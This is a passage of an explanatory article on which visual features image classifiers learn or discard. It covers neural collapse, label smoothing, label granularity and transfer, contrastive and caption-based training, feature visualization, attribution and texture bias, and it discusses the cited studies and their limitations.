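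Even for training pictures, the network's features may hold more detail than they seem to. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "deer or truck". A network trained on the five labels showed the expected collapse into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

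Yang and colleagues used these smaller clusters to reconstruct ten labels, then trained a linear classifier on the network's features with the reconstructed labels. The classifier got more than 93% of test pictures right, about as many as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

This shows that the labels alone don't determine the features, but the choice of merged classes made it fairly easy for the features to keep detail about the original classes. Four of the five pairs combined a vehicle with an animal. To separate "airplane or dog" from "deer or truck", a network has to tell airplanes from trucks and dogs from deer, so it needs to recognise both members of each pair. A better test would merge classes whose differences don't help with the task.

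Baena, Drumetz and Gripon (2022) come closer to this with an experiment in *Preserving Fine-Grain Feature Information in Classification via Entropic Regularization*. They trained a network only to classify the person in a photograph as over or under 36, and at each epoch they tried to recover the person's exact age from the features. The error in the recovered age fell at first, then rose considerably while the error on the over-or-under task stayed stable. The network had learned more about age than its labels required, and further training removed some of that information. However, they recovered the ages from a single number per picture, which has much less room for unused detail than an ordinary image classifier's features.

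### Different pictures with identical logits

Another way to measure what a classifier leaves out is to change a picture as much as possible without changing the output. A network is invariant to a change if its output stays the same. Some invariance is useful, since a husky that moves to the left of the picture is still a husky. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call invariance excessive when the output stays the same even though a person would say the picture now shows a different class.

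They built an invertible network, which turns a picture into an equally long list of numbers and can run backwards to recover the picture exactly. The classifier uses only a small part of the list, which serves as the logits. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, so it was a reasonable stand-in for ordinary classifiers.

Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one picture with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. This worked for almost any pair of pictures. They got similar results on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by adjusting pictures step by step until the logits nearly matched.

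A picture contains far more than 1,000 numbers, so many different pictures must share the same 1,000 logits. Surprisingly, these include natural-looking pictures of entirely different things. But Jacobsen and colleagues constructed these pictures deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such pictures would occur in use.

An experiment on handwritten digits measured more directly what the logits leave out. The logits of an invertible network misclassified 0.39% of test digits, while a separate classifier trained only on the numbers ignored in the network's decision misclassified 0.34%. The ignored numbers therefore contained enough information to identify nearly every digit. An invertible network has to keep all the information about the picture, but cross-entropy did not require it to use this duplicate evidence in its decision.

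Jacobsen and colleagues then changed the loss to penalise the network if a second classifier could predict the digit from the ignored numbers. That classifier's error rose to 27.7%, while the error from the logits stayed almost the same, at 0.38%. To test whether this made the network more robust, they added clues to the correct digit to the training pictures. One was a single pixel whose position depended on the digit, and the other was a background texture. At test time they removed the pixel, or paired the textures with digits at random.

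| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, changed loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The lower two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same network. Changing the loss helped considerably, but the network still got most digits wrong when the textures were random.

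Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that training a network to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its pictures can make excessive invariance worse. Such training teaches the network to keep its answer when the picture changes, and some of those changes may alter what the picture shows.

### Changing the loss changes what the network keeps

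A much more common change to the loss is label smoothing. Ordinary cross-entropy has a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target, often 10%, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With our four classes, the target becomes 0.925 for "husky" and 0.025 for each of the others. If $t_k$ is the target for class $k$, the push on the features becomes

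$$\sum_k (t_k - p_k)\,w_k$$

With label smoothing, the features of the husky picture still move away from the "malamute" and "tabby" templates. But "teapot" has a probability of only 0.01, below its target, so the features now move slightly towards the "teapot" template. Label smoothing pushes the network towards giving every wrong class the same probability, even though a husky looks more like a malamute than a teapot.

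Müller and colleagues showed this by plotting the features of three ImageNet classes: toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). With ordinary targets, the pictures formed broad clusters, and some poodles were closer to the tench than others. With label smoothing, the clusters became tighter and these differences in distance almost disappeared. The network's accuracy was 80.9% with or without label smoothing, so the change in features could not be detected from accuracy alone.

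The loss of information did hurt distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. With label smoothing, the teacher's error rate fell to 0.59%, but its student's rose to 0.91%, because the student had less to learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to the wrong digits.

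*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) found the same tightening but disputed whether it was a disadvantage, because label smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish. This helps to tell the two poodles apart, even if the features contain less information about how one poodle differs from another.

A loss can also encourage a network to keep more detail. In the experiment on age, the error on exact age fell briefly and then rose with both ordinary cross-entropy and label smoothing. When Baena and colleagues added a term that rewards varied features, the error fell further and stayed low, although the labels still recorded only whether each person was over or under 36.

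These changes may not reach far into the network. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares networks trained on ImageNet with a range of losses, many of which gave better accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy. Some losses separated the classes much more strongly than others, but the networks differed visibly only in their last few layers. All the losses were for classification, so this doesn't show what the earlier layers would learn if the network also had to model the picture.

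## What changes with a thousand classes, or one for every image?

Fur was useless for telling dogs from cats because nearly all of them have it. Now suppose we add teapots as a third class, with each class making up a third of the photographs. With the same invented figures, fur alone lowers the average loss from 1.10 to 0.54. Training now favors detecting fur, even though the dogs and cats haven't changed. Adding wolves instead would have made collars useful in the same way.

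A network with two classes has one pair to tell apart, while a network with 1,000 classes has 499,500. It doesn't need a separate feature for each pair, because classes can share features. Ten perfectly reliable yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of 1,000 classes its own. But real features are less reliable, since a husky may shut its eyes or turn its back to the camera, so it helps to have several ways to make the same distinction. The features also depend on which classes are included, and a network trained only to distinguish 1,000 kinds of furniture would have no reason to detect snouts.

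### Fewer labels for the same pictures

Researchers usually test how rich a network's features are by transfer learning. They train the network on one task (pretraining) and then use its features for another. They can keep the features fixed and train only a new last layer, or fine-tune the network by training all its weights further on the new task. Fine-tuning can build features that were missing, so it is a weaker test of what pretraining produced.

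In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) changed only the labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures. They used WordNet to merge related classes, so a macaque might be labelled just a monkey. They trained the 2012 network design from scratch on each set of labels, then fine-tuned each network to find objects in photographs and to recognise 397 kinds of scene.

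| Pretraining | Object detection score (out of 100) | Scene accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 58.3 | 52.2% |
| 127 classes | 55.5 | 48.7% |
| None | 41.3 | 35.7% |

With 127 classes, the network kept about four fifths of the benefit of pretraining. On scenes, 753 or 918 classes worked slightly better than all 1,000.

Huh and colleagues also tested the features without fine-tuning. They took pictures from fine classes that had not been used as labels in training, and checked whether the picture with the most similar features came from the same fine class. Training on 127 classes gave an accuracy only about 15% lower than training on all 1,000. For example, a network trained to label macaques only as "monkey" could often match one macaque with another.

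This counts against a strict version of the claim that a classifier learns only what its labels require. However, a classifier with 127 classes must still tell many similar animals apart, and the features it uses to do this may also differ between kinds of monkey. Huh and colleagues tested only one network design and suspected that their target tasks were too similar to ImageNet to be demanding.

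Another of their experiments shows that adding classes can make a network perform worse. They divided ImageNet into 522 classes of mostly inanimate things and 478 classes of mostly living things. On both groups, a network trained on all 1,000 classes and then given a new last layer for the group did worse than a network trained on that group alone. When they divided the classes at random instead, so that similar breeds of dog ended up in different groups, the extra classes helped. A network seems to get better at recognising huskies by learning about poodles, but perhaps not by learning about fire trucks. When all the layers were trained for longer, the extra classes helped with the inanimate group but still not with the living things.

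### Common features and rare ones

The number of classes matters much more when the new task requires fine distinctions. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a network on the full ImageNet collection, again merging classes with WordNet, and then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 classes.

| Number of pretraining classes | Accuracy on the 1,000 classes |
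|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on the standard 1,000 classes reached 77.91%, so pretraining on about ten times as many pictures did not help when those pictures had only 519 different labels. The finest labels also had the advantage of matching the 1,000 target classes most closely, since both come from the same collection.

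Hong and colleagues explain the trend with a simplified mathematical model of pictures. Suppose the coarse classes are dogs and cats, each divided into breeds, and each picture is made of separate patches. In an easy picture of a husky, some patches contain a feature that all dogs share, some contain a feature only huskies have, and the rest are noise. In a hard picture, the husky feature remains, but noise replaces the shared dog feature and a few patches contain a faint trace of the feature that all cats share.

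They prove that a small network trained on easy pictures with the labels "dog" and "cat" will classify new easy pictures almost perfectly, but will still get a substantial share of hard pictures wrong, even if it trains for as long as is practical. If the same network trains on breed labels instead, it learns to tell dogs from cats in both easy and hard pictures.

The push on the features helps explain why. The detector for the shared feature develops first, like the fur detector earlier, because it has more pictures to learn from. Once the network is confident in "dog", little push remains to form a husky detector. Breed labels require the network to separate a husky from a malamute, which the shared feature can't do, so the push remains strong until the network learns a feature that can.

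The model is deliberately extreme, with no hard pictures in the training set and features that are all uncorrelated and equally strong. Real breeds differ in many ways that also help to separate dogs from other animals, which may be why Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on coarse labels learned a fair amount of fine detail. The theorem is a good reason to expect networks to learn rare features less well from coarse labels, but real networks don't ignore those features completely.

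Labels can also be too fine. Hong and colleagues pretrained networks on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things organized by biological classification, and tested them on its 11 broadest groups. They used the same photographs for both stages, so only the labels changed. Biological labels reduced the error, but it rose again when the classes became too narrow. Giving each photograph its own label produced a very high error, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the network using trivial details to tell photographs apart. Random labels also worked badly, so having many classes helps only if the differences between them are relevant to the new task.

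Even a long list of classes can leave out fine distinctions. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that the standard ImageNet training set contains 12,455 pictures of cars, more than Stanford Cars, a collection made for recognising cars. But ImageNet has only 10 broad classes of car, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196, by make, model and year. Pretraining on ImageNet helped only marginally on tasks like this. On a similar collection of aircraft, fine-tuning a pretrained network gave 89.0% accuracy, compared with 88.8% for training from scratch.

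### Better separation, worse features

When a network has to learn only the class "sports car", the differences between car models are variation within that class. Neural collapse removes this kind of variation, so a network that separates its training classes more cleanly could have features that are less useful for other tasks.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* tests this with nine losses, training eight networks with each. To measure class separation, the researchers divided the average distance between the features of pictures in the same class by the average distance between the features of any two pictures, then subtracted the result from one. The value is 0 if pictures in the same class are no more alike than any two pictures, and 1 if all the pictures in each class have identical features. They then tested the features on eight other collections,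 including Stanford Cars.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, fixed features | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax computes each logit from the angle between the features and the template, ignoring their lengths. It gave the best ImageNet accuracy of these four losses, but its fixed features were far worse for recognising cars. Across the nine losses, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on the other collections (rank correlation −0.93).

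A correlation across nine losses isn't conclusive, because the losses differ in many ways. A test within a single loss is more convincing. In cosine softmax, the temperature controls how strongly the classes separate. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, while accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

The researchers conclude that strongly separated features "overfit" the training classes. These features worked better than the others for relearning the ImageNet classes from a limited number of pictures. Slightly greater separation also helped on a collection of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are ImageNet classes. The harm appears mainly when the new task needs distinctions that the old one didn't.

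The last column of the table shows that fine-tuning almost removes the difference. This fits the finding that the losses changed only the last few layers. The earlier layers still contain enough information about a car, or are a good enough starting point, for fine-tuning to produce the missing features.

### Every picture its own class

Instance discrimination gives each picture its own class. On the standard ImageNet training set, this produces 1,281,167 classes without anyone labelling a picture. Each time a picture comes up, the training program changes it at random, for example by cropping it or altering its colours, and the network has to identify the original.

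The loss is still cross-entropy, and the push on the features still has one term for each wrong answer, but each wrong answer is now another picture. For a husky on a lawn, the most probable wrong answers are the pictures most like it, such as another husky on another lawn. When both pictures had the label "husky", the network didn't have to distinguish them to classify them correctly. Now they are neighbours, so the markings on the coat, the pose and the shape of the lawn become useful. The random changes determine which features stay useless. If they alter colour freely, for instance, the network can't use colour to identify a picture.

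With 2,048 features per picture, a last layer with 1,281,167 templates would need about 2.6 billion weights. Contrastive learning avoids this by making two altered copies of each picture and using the features of one as the template for the other. The network has to match the two copies, usually among the other pictures in the same batch, the small set it processes at one time.

In *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained networks on three tasks using the same 512 synthetic pictures, which were made of large and small patches. Sorting the pictures into 32 classes depended on the large patches, sorting them into 128 classes depended on the small ones, and identifying each picture depended on both. The networks learned different patterns depending on the task.

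The practical problem that interests them is visual search. Someone who searches with a picture of a husky wants to see huskies, but the available labels may say only "dog". Training on "dog" makes different breeds too similar. Instance discrimination has the opposite problem, because it separates two pictures of huskies as readily as a husky from a poodle, often by details that don't matter. Xu and colleagues therefore add the two losses:

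$$L = L_{\text{coarse}} + \lambda L_{\text{instance}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the coarse loss, which keeps dogs together, and the instance loss, which preserves differences between individual dogs. In the reported experiments, combining the two losses made the features significantly better for fine classes that had no labels in training.

*Grafit* (2020) addresses the same problem with a similar test. In one version, a network learns the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, and then has to distinguish the 100 classes within them. For example, after learning only "large carnivore", it has to tell bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves apart.

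### Captions as classes

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures with captions. As *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) explains, it trains one network for pictures and another for text, increasing the similarity between matching pairs and reducing it between pairs that don't match. For picture $i$ in a batch, the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

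where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. This is cross-entropy again, with the captions in the batch as the list of classes and their features as the templates. A second loss of the same form runs in the other direction, from captions to pictures.

The classes change with every batch. If the other captions describe teapots and trucks, detecting a dog is enough to match an image to the caption "a husky on a lawn". If another caption is "a husky in the snow", the network also has to detect the lawn, so the background can be part of the right answer.

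Larger batches make close neighbours more likely. Suppose that one caption in a hundred describes a dog. In a batch of 32, a picture of a dog has a 27% chance of being compared with at least one dog caption besides its own. In a batch of 1,000, it will be compared with about ten on average.

| Training task | Correct answer for a husky on a lawn | Closest neighbours | Examples of useful features |
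|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | "Dog" | Cats | Snout |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes | "Husky" | Similar dog breeds | Eye colour, coat |
| Instance discrimination | This picture | Pictures of similar huskies | Markings, pose, shape of the lawn |
| CLIP | This picture's caption | Similar captions in the batch | Whatever distinguishes the captions |

All four tasks reward the network for telling the right answer from alternatives, and none requires it to reproduce the picture. The more recent SigLIP replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each picture-caption pair, so it still discriminates. Its successor, SigLIP 2, adds other kinds of training, including a decoder and self-supervised objectives, according to *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder*.

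Existing networks differ in their training data as well as their training task, so comparing them can't show how much the task matters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, therefore trained CLIP and DINO on the same pictures with the same network design and settings. DINO learns without labels or captions by making its outputs for different crops of a picture agree. It doesn't directly compare each picture with others, so it isn't strictly instance discrimination.

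The two networks had similar accuracy on ImageNet but different features. CLIP's features captured more about object categories and written text, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. When Liu and colleagues connected them to language models and tested them on 20 sets of questions about pictures, CLIP did better on questions that involved a lot of text, and DINO did slightly better on those that depended mainly on visual detail. A caption is more likely to name an object than to describe its exact shade, so we would expect roughly this difference from the choice of neighbours.

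*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) also includes a network trained on ImageNet labels. All the networks had information about text in their earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3, a later version of DINO, still had it in their final layers. The label-trained network therefore lost information it had already computed. But the networks were trained on different images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the data.

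*DINOv3* (2025) trains a network on about 1.7 billion images and compares its features with those of networks trained on captions, using tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. These tasks need information about each part of a picture, which a single label or caption rarely provides. But *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the selection of DINOv3's training images relied on unlisted collections, and that no removal of duplicates was documented. Some of DINOv3's advantage on standard tests could therefore come from having trained on pictures similar or identical to those in the tests.

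### Could enough classes reveal everything?

If each new neighbour adds a useful distinction, enough neighbours might force a classifier to learn everything that varies between pictures. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that this happens under certain conditions. This proof is the strongest theoretical argument against the idea that discriminative training gives a network a narrow set of features.

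They suppose that each picture comes from a list of hidden properties, $z$, such as the size and position of an object. The theorem states that the best possible classifier has features that are a linear transformation of $z$. A linear probe could then read every hidden property from the features, even though the labels name only the class. The main assumptions are:

- Each list of properties produces a different picture, so in principle the picture contains enough information to recover them.
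- Each class has a typical list of properties, $v_c$, and its pictures scatter around it equally in every direction. The amount of scatter is the same for every class.
- The typical lists differ from each other in every direction. With $d$ hidden properties, this takes at least $d + 1$ classes.
- The network has as many features as there are hidden properties, and training reaches the lowest possible average loss over all the pictures that the process could produce.

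The lists are points on a sphere, and the scatter follows a distribution that resembles a normal distribution wrapped around it. If the classes are equally common, the logarithm of the odds of class $c$ against class $a$ is $\kappa\,(v_c - v_a) \cdot z$, where $\kappa$ is larger when the pictures lie closer to their class's typical list. The best classifier has to reproduce these odds. If $h$ stands for its features, and we include any scaling in the templates, then

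$$(w_c - w_a) \cdot h = \kappa\,(v_c - v_a) \cdot z$$

Each comparison between classes gives one equation that connects the features with the hidden properties. Two classes give only one equation, which isn't enough to recover several properties, but $d + 1$ suitable classes give $d$ independent equations, enough to recover all $d$ properties.

The argument depends on the same differences between templates that determine the push on the features, so the classifier can miss a property that is the same, on average, in every class. Suppose that lighting is one of the hidden properties and that every class has the same typical lighting. Then $v_c - v_a$ contains no lighting for any pair of classes, and the equations don't constrain lighting. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the classes differ in every direction. So it supports the idea that more classes teach more features, but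 it doesn't show that a classifier learns properties with the same average in every class.

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the result on simulated data that met their assumptions. They measured how much of the variation in the hidden properties a linear function of the features could explain. With 100 classes, it explained 99.8% for 5 hidden properties, 97.2% for 10 and 82.1% for 20. Making the classes more compact by raising $\kappa$ from 10 to 50 reduced the share explained from 99.7% to 65.5%. These simulations are much simpler than ImageNet, whose photographs surely have more than 20 hidden properties.

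They then trained networks to name the objects in several collections of simple or computer-generated pictures and in one collection of real photographs of a robot arm's surroundings. On one computer-generated collection, a linear probe's estimates of object size correlated with the true sizes at 0.99, compared with 0.21 when the probe used the raw pixels. For horizontal position in the real photographs, the correlation was 0.83, compared with 0.14 for raw pixels.

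The theorem may not explain these results. One of the datasets, dSprites, has only three shapes, and each appears equally often in every position. The classes therefore don't differ in their typical position, and there are too few of them to meet the theorem's condition. Yet the correlation for position was 0.99. Raw pixels already gave 0.92, and the network's design may preserve position whatever the labels are.

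Real image collections violate other assumptions too. Part of a cow may be hidden behind a fence, so different cows can produce the same picture. Some classes vary far more than others, and some properties vary together, such as the brightness of an animal and of the wall behind it. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that an object's orientation doesn't fit their sphere, since the possible rotations have a different geometry.

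Another difficulty is that a real network can become almost certain about every training picture. Its features can then undergo neural collapse, losing most of the variation within a class. The theorem requires the features to keep this variation. Its classes overlap, so the best classifier is never completely certain, and its exact probabilities contain information about where a picture lies within its class.

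The last test used ImageNet-X, a set of ImageNet pictures in which people have marked properties such as unusual shape, texture or brightness. Linear probes on two ordinary ImageNet classifiers could detect most of these properties significantly better than chance. This suggests that the features of a 1,000-class classifier contain a good deal of information besides the class. But some properties, such as unusual brightness, were also detectable from the raw pixels or from a network with random weights, so finding them in a trained network doesn't show that it learned them from the labels.

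## What do the features inside a trained classifier look like?

A probe can find only properties a researcher has thought of in advance, such as the size of an object or the brightness of a picture. Feature visualization instead starts with a unit, a single detector that a convolutional network applies at every position in the picture. The researcher searches for an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible.

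The search works much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It begins with an image $x$ of random noise. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, the program computes how a small change in each pixel would affect $a(x)$, then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the program repeats the step many times.

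This simple version rarely gives a useful picture. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, the search tends to find fine, repetitive noise that activates the unit strongly but never occurs in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes some genuine edges along with the noise. They can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. Constraining the search with a generative model of photographs gives the most realistic results, but nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the classifier or from that model.

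The same search can produce an image for a whole class by maximising its logit, but maximising the class's probability gives worse images. *Feature Visualization* offers two possible explanations. The first is that the easiest way to raise the probability of "husky" is often to remove evidence for the other classes, without making the image look more like a husky. The second is that softmax makes the search harder. A reformulation meant to make the search easier didn't seem to help, which slightly favours the first explanation.

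### From edges to dog heads

Much of this research concerns InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that won the 2014 ImageNet competition. Its first layer consists mostly of detectors for edges and colour contrasts, as in other image networks. The next few layers combine these into detectors for lines, curves, small circles and eyes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) describes how the features then progress through rich textures and three-dimensional structure to ears, snouts, heads and legs. *Zoom In*, a later article on the same network, describes how it combines features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog head.

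Edges and curves help distinguish almost anything, so the choice of classes probably matters less for the first layers than for later ones. But some fairly early units already seem to reflect ImageNet's many dog classes. They respond to fur that parts in a particular direction, like the hair on a person's head.

Units are easy to mislabel. One unit in the same layer as the fur detectors appears to detect whiskers that point to the left, although the labelled objects it correlates with would suggest a cat detector. Another, in the next layer, seems to respond mostly to fur, although its visualization contains two eyes and some downward curves, which make it look like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* generated several images for this unit at once and rewarded them for being different from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that fur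 mattered more. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

Other units do depend on the parts of a head. One in the next layer responds to a snout, eyes and fur in the right arrangement. Some units have no obvious single meaning, such as one that responds to cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. A network may spread a feature over several units or use one unit for several features, so the number of units is only a rough guide to the number of features.

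Visualizations can also show nothing recognisable. *Peeking inside Convnets*, a blog post about a smaller network called VGG-S, includes several that make sense only next to the photographs that activate the same units most strongly. One unit detected grids, and others detected blurred backgrounds. The method worked less well on deeper networks, including InceptionV1, where the centre of an image was often informative but the edges filled with random detail.

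By contrast, the photographs that most activate a unit can include details it doesn't respond to. They might all show a dog's whole head when the unit responds only to the markings on the muzzle. A generated image has less irrelevant detail, because the search adds only what raises the activation, apart from what the constraints contribute. So a visualization is reasonable evidence that a pattern can activate a unit, but not that the unit responds to nothing else. These checks come mostly from people who developed or used the method, and they picked the examples for illustration, so we can't use them to estimate how often a visualization misleads.

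### How a floppy ear raises a logit

To find out what the network does with a feature, researchers use attribution, which estimates how much the feature contributes to a particular logit. A simple estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the effect that a small change in it would have on the logit:

$$\text{contribution of feature } i \text{ to class } k \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_i}$$

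For the last layer, this is exactly the feature times its weight. For earlier layers it is an approximation, because the layers in between don't respond in proportion to changes in the feature.

Olah and Satyanarayan combined attribution with visualization, so that a researcher sees "the floppy ear detector fired" instead of a unit number. On a photograph of a dog, the floppy-ear feature raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". The code they released for reproducing their results uses a photograph of a dog and a cat as an example. It sorts one layer's activations into six groups and estimates how much each group contributes to the logits for "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat", a kind of striped cat.

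| Group of activations | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | Labrador by 4.3 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | Labrador by 4.1 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | Labrador by 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | Neither |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | Tiger cat by 1.7 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | Tiger cat by 2.9 |

How a group affects the choice between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" depends on the difference between its effects on the two logits, not on the Labrador's logit alone. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it does little to help decide between the two animals, although it may help to rule out a teapot. Group 3 lowers both logits but lowers the cat's more, so it makes "Labrador retriever" more likely relative to "tiger cat".

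These figures describe one photograph. A feature that only corrects for the lighting may make a large contribution, just as it may have a large weight in a linear classifier.

### Why are there so many dog detectors?

DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, made feature visualization famous. It starts with an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects in it, by raising the sum of the squared activations:

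$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_i a_i^2 = 2\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$$

Each unit influences the pixels in proportion to its activation. If a cloud weakly activates a dog detector, the program makes the cloud slightly more dog-like, which activates the detector more strongly and increases its influence on the next step. With InceptionV1, this process often produced a landscape full of dogs.

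*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* traces the dogs in DeepDream images to ImageNet's many dog breeds, which make up 12% of the data. It also shows that DeepDream images from networks trained on places and on cars contain different structures, so the dogs come from the training data rather than the program.

*Peeking inside Convnets* found something similar in visualizations of all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-S. Around 50 of the units detected something to do with dogs, and only one clearly detected something to do with cats. One person made this informal count by eye, and could easily have mistaken a unit that merely responds to fur for a dog detector.

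One explanation is that a network trains on more pictures of dogs than of anything else that looks so consistent. If units were divided in proportion to training pictures, dogs would have about 61 of the 512 units, and ImageNet's five breeds of domestic cat would have two or three. The informal count is close to this.

The other explanation is that breeds are hard to tell apart, so later in training a husky's features are shaped mostly by the need to distinguish it from other dogs. Separating 120 similar breeds could take many detectors for muzzles, ears and coats, while a class that looks like nothing else might need only a few. This would also produce far more dog detectors than cat detectors, since there are few cat breeds to separate.

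ImageNet has many classes of household objects, but they rarely appear in DeepDream's images. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* suggests that this is because household objects have little in common visually. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a saxophone and an umbrella share almost no visual features. A feature's prominence may therefore depend on how many pictures it is useful for, rather than on how many pictures a broad category contains.

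To separate the explanations, an experimenter could train three networks:

| Network | Dog pictures | Dog labels | If frequency matters | If separating breeds matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | 120 breeds | Many dog detectors | Many dog detectors |
| Merged labels | All | "Dog" | Still many | Far fewer |
| Fewer pictures | One tenth | 120 breeds | Far fewer | Still many |

People who don't know which network they are looking at should count the detectors, using photographs as well as visualizations. Merging the breeds would also create one class 120 times as large as any other, so a fair test would need another network with an equally large class made from unrelated objects. Both explanations could be partly right.

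Huh and colleagues merged ImageNet classes but didn't count how many units responded to dogs. Their results suggest that merging the dog breeds into one class wouldn't remove all the detail about dogs from the features.

The same reasoning may apply to people. Only three of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as "scuba diver", are kinds of person. *Peeking inside Convnets* includes a visualization of a collar in which the face above it is little more than a flesh-coloured blob. The author suggests that the network may not have needed to learn the details of faces, but also that the blob could be an artefact of the method.

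### An arm on a dumbbell and a sofa with spots

Some units respond to things that help identify an animal but aren't part of it, such as a collar or a forest in the background. A well-known example of this kind of feature comes from "Inceptionism", the 2015 post in which Google engineers introduced the images that led to DeepDream. When they generated images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

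The search changed pixels only to raise the logit for "dumbbell" or to satisfy its constraints. The constraints kept neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs, and that wouldn't produce an arm. So the arm probably raised the logit. But the images don't show how much the network depended on the arm. Testing that would require showing the network photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor and of arms without dumbbells.

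In other cases the feature belongs to the object but is only a small part of it. In a well-known example, an ImageNet network called CaffeNet labelled a photograph of a sofa with a leopard-print cover "jaguar", even though ImageNet has a class for sofas ("studio couch"). Several commercial image-recognition services also got it wrong, at least when the sofa was turned on its side.

Spots are a core feature of a jaguar, and they are especially useful to a classifier that must also recognise leopards and cheetahs. A jaguar's spots form large rings, often with a smaller spot inside, while a leopard's rings are smaller and a cheetah has plain black spots. Detecting these patterns would help a network separate the three cats much more than detecting four legs and a head, which all three have.

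That explanation of the mistake is plausible, but a single photograph can't confirm it. The sofa's shape may have been hard to recognise for some other reason, and a network trained without cheetahs and leopards might have made the same mistake, because almost nothing else in ImageNet has such a coat.

### Do classifiers rely on texture or shape?

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes how Robert Geirhos and his colleagues came to suspect that networks depend on texture. Slight noise in a picture can make a network fail even though people barely notice it. The noise leaves an object's outline more or less intact but quickly distorts its fine structure.

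*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) tested whether people and convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects by shape or by texture, using pictures in which the two conflict. A program combined the shape from a picture of one object with the texture from another, for example to make a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly chose the shape ("cat" in this example), while CNNs trained on ImageNet mostly chose the texture ("elephant").

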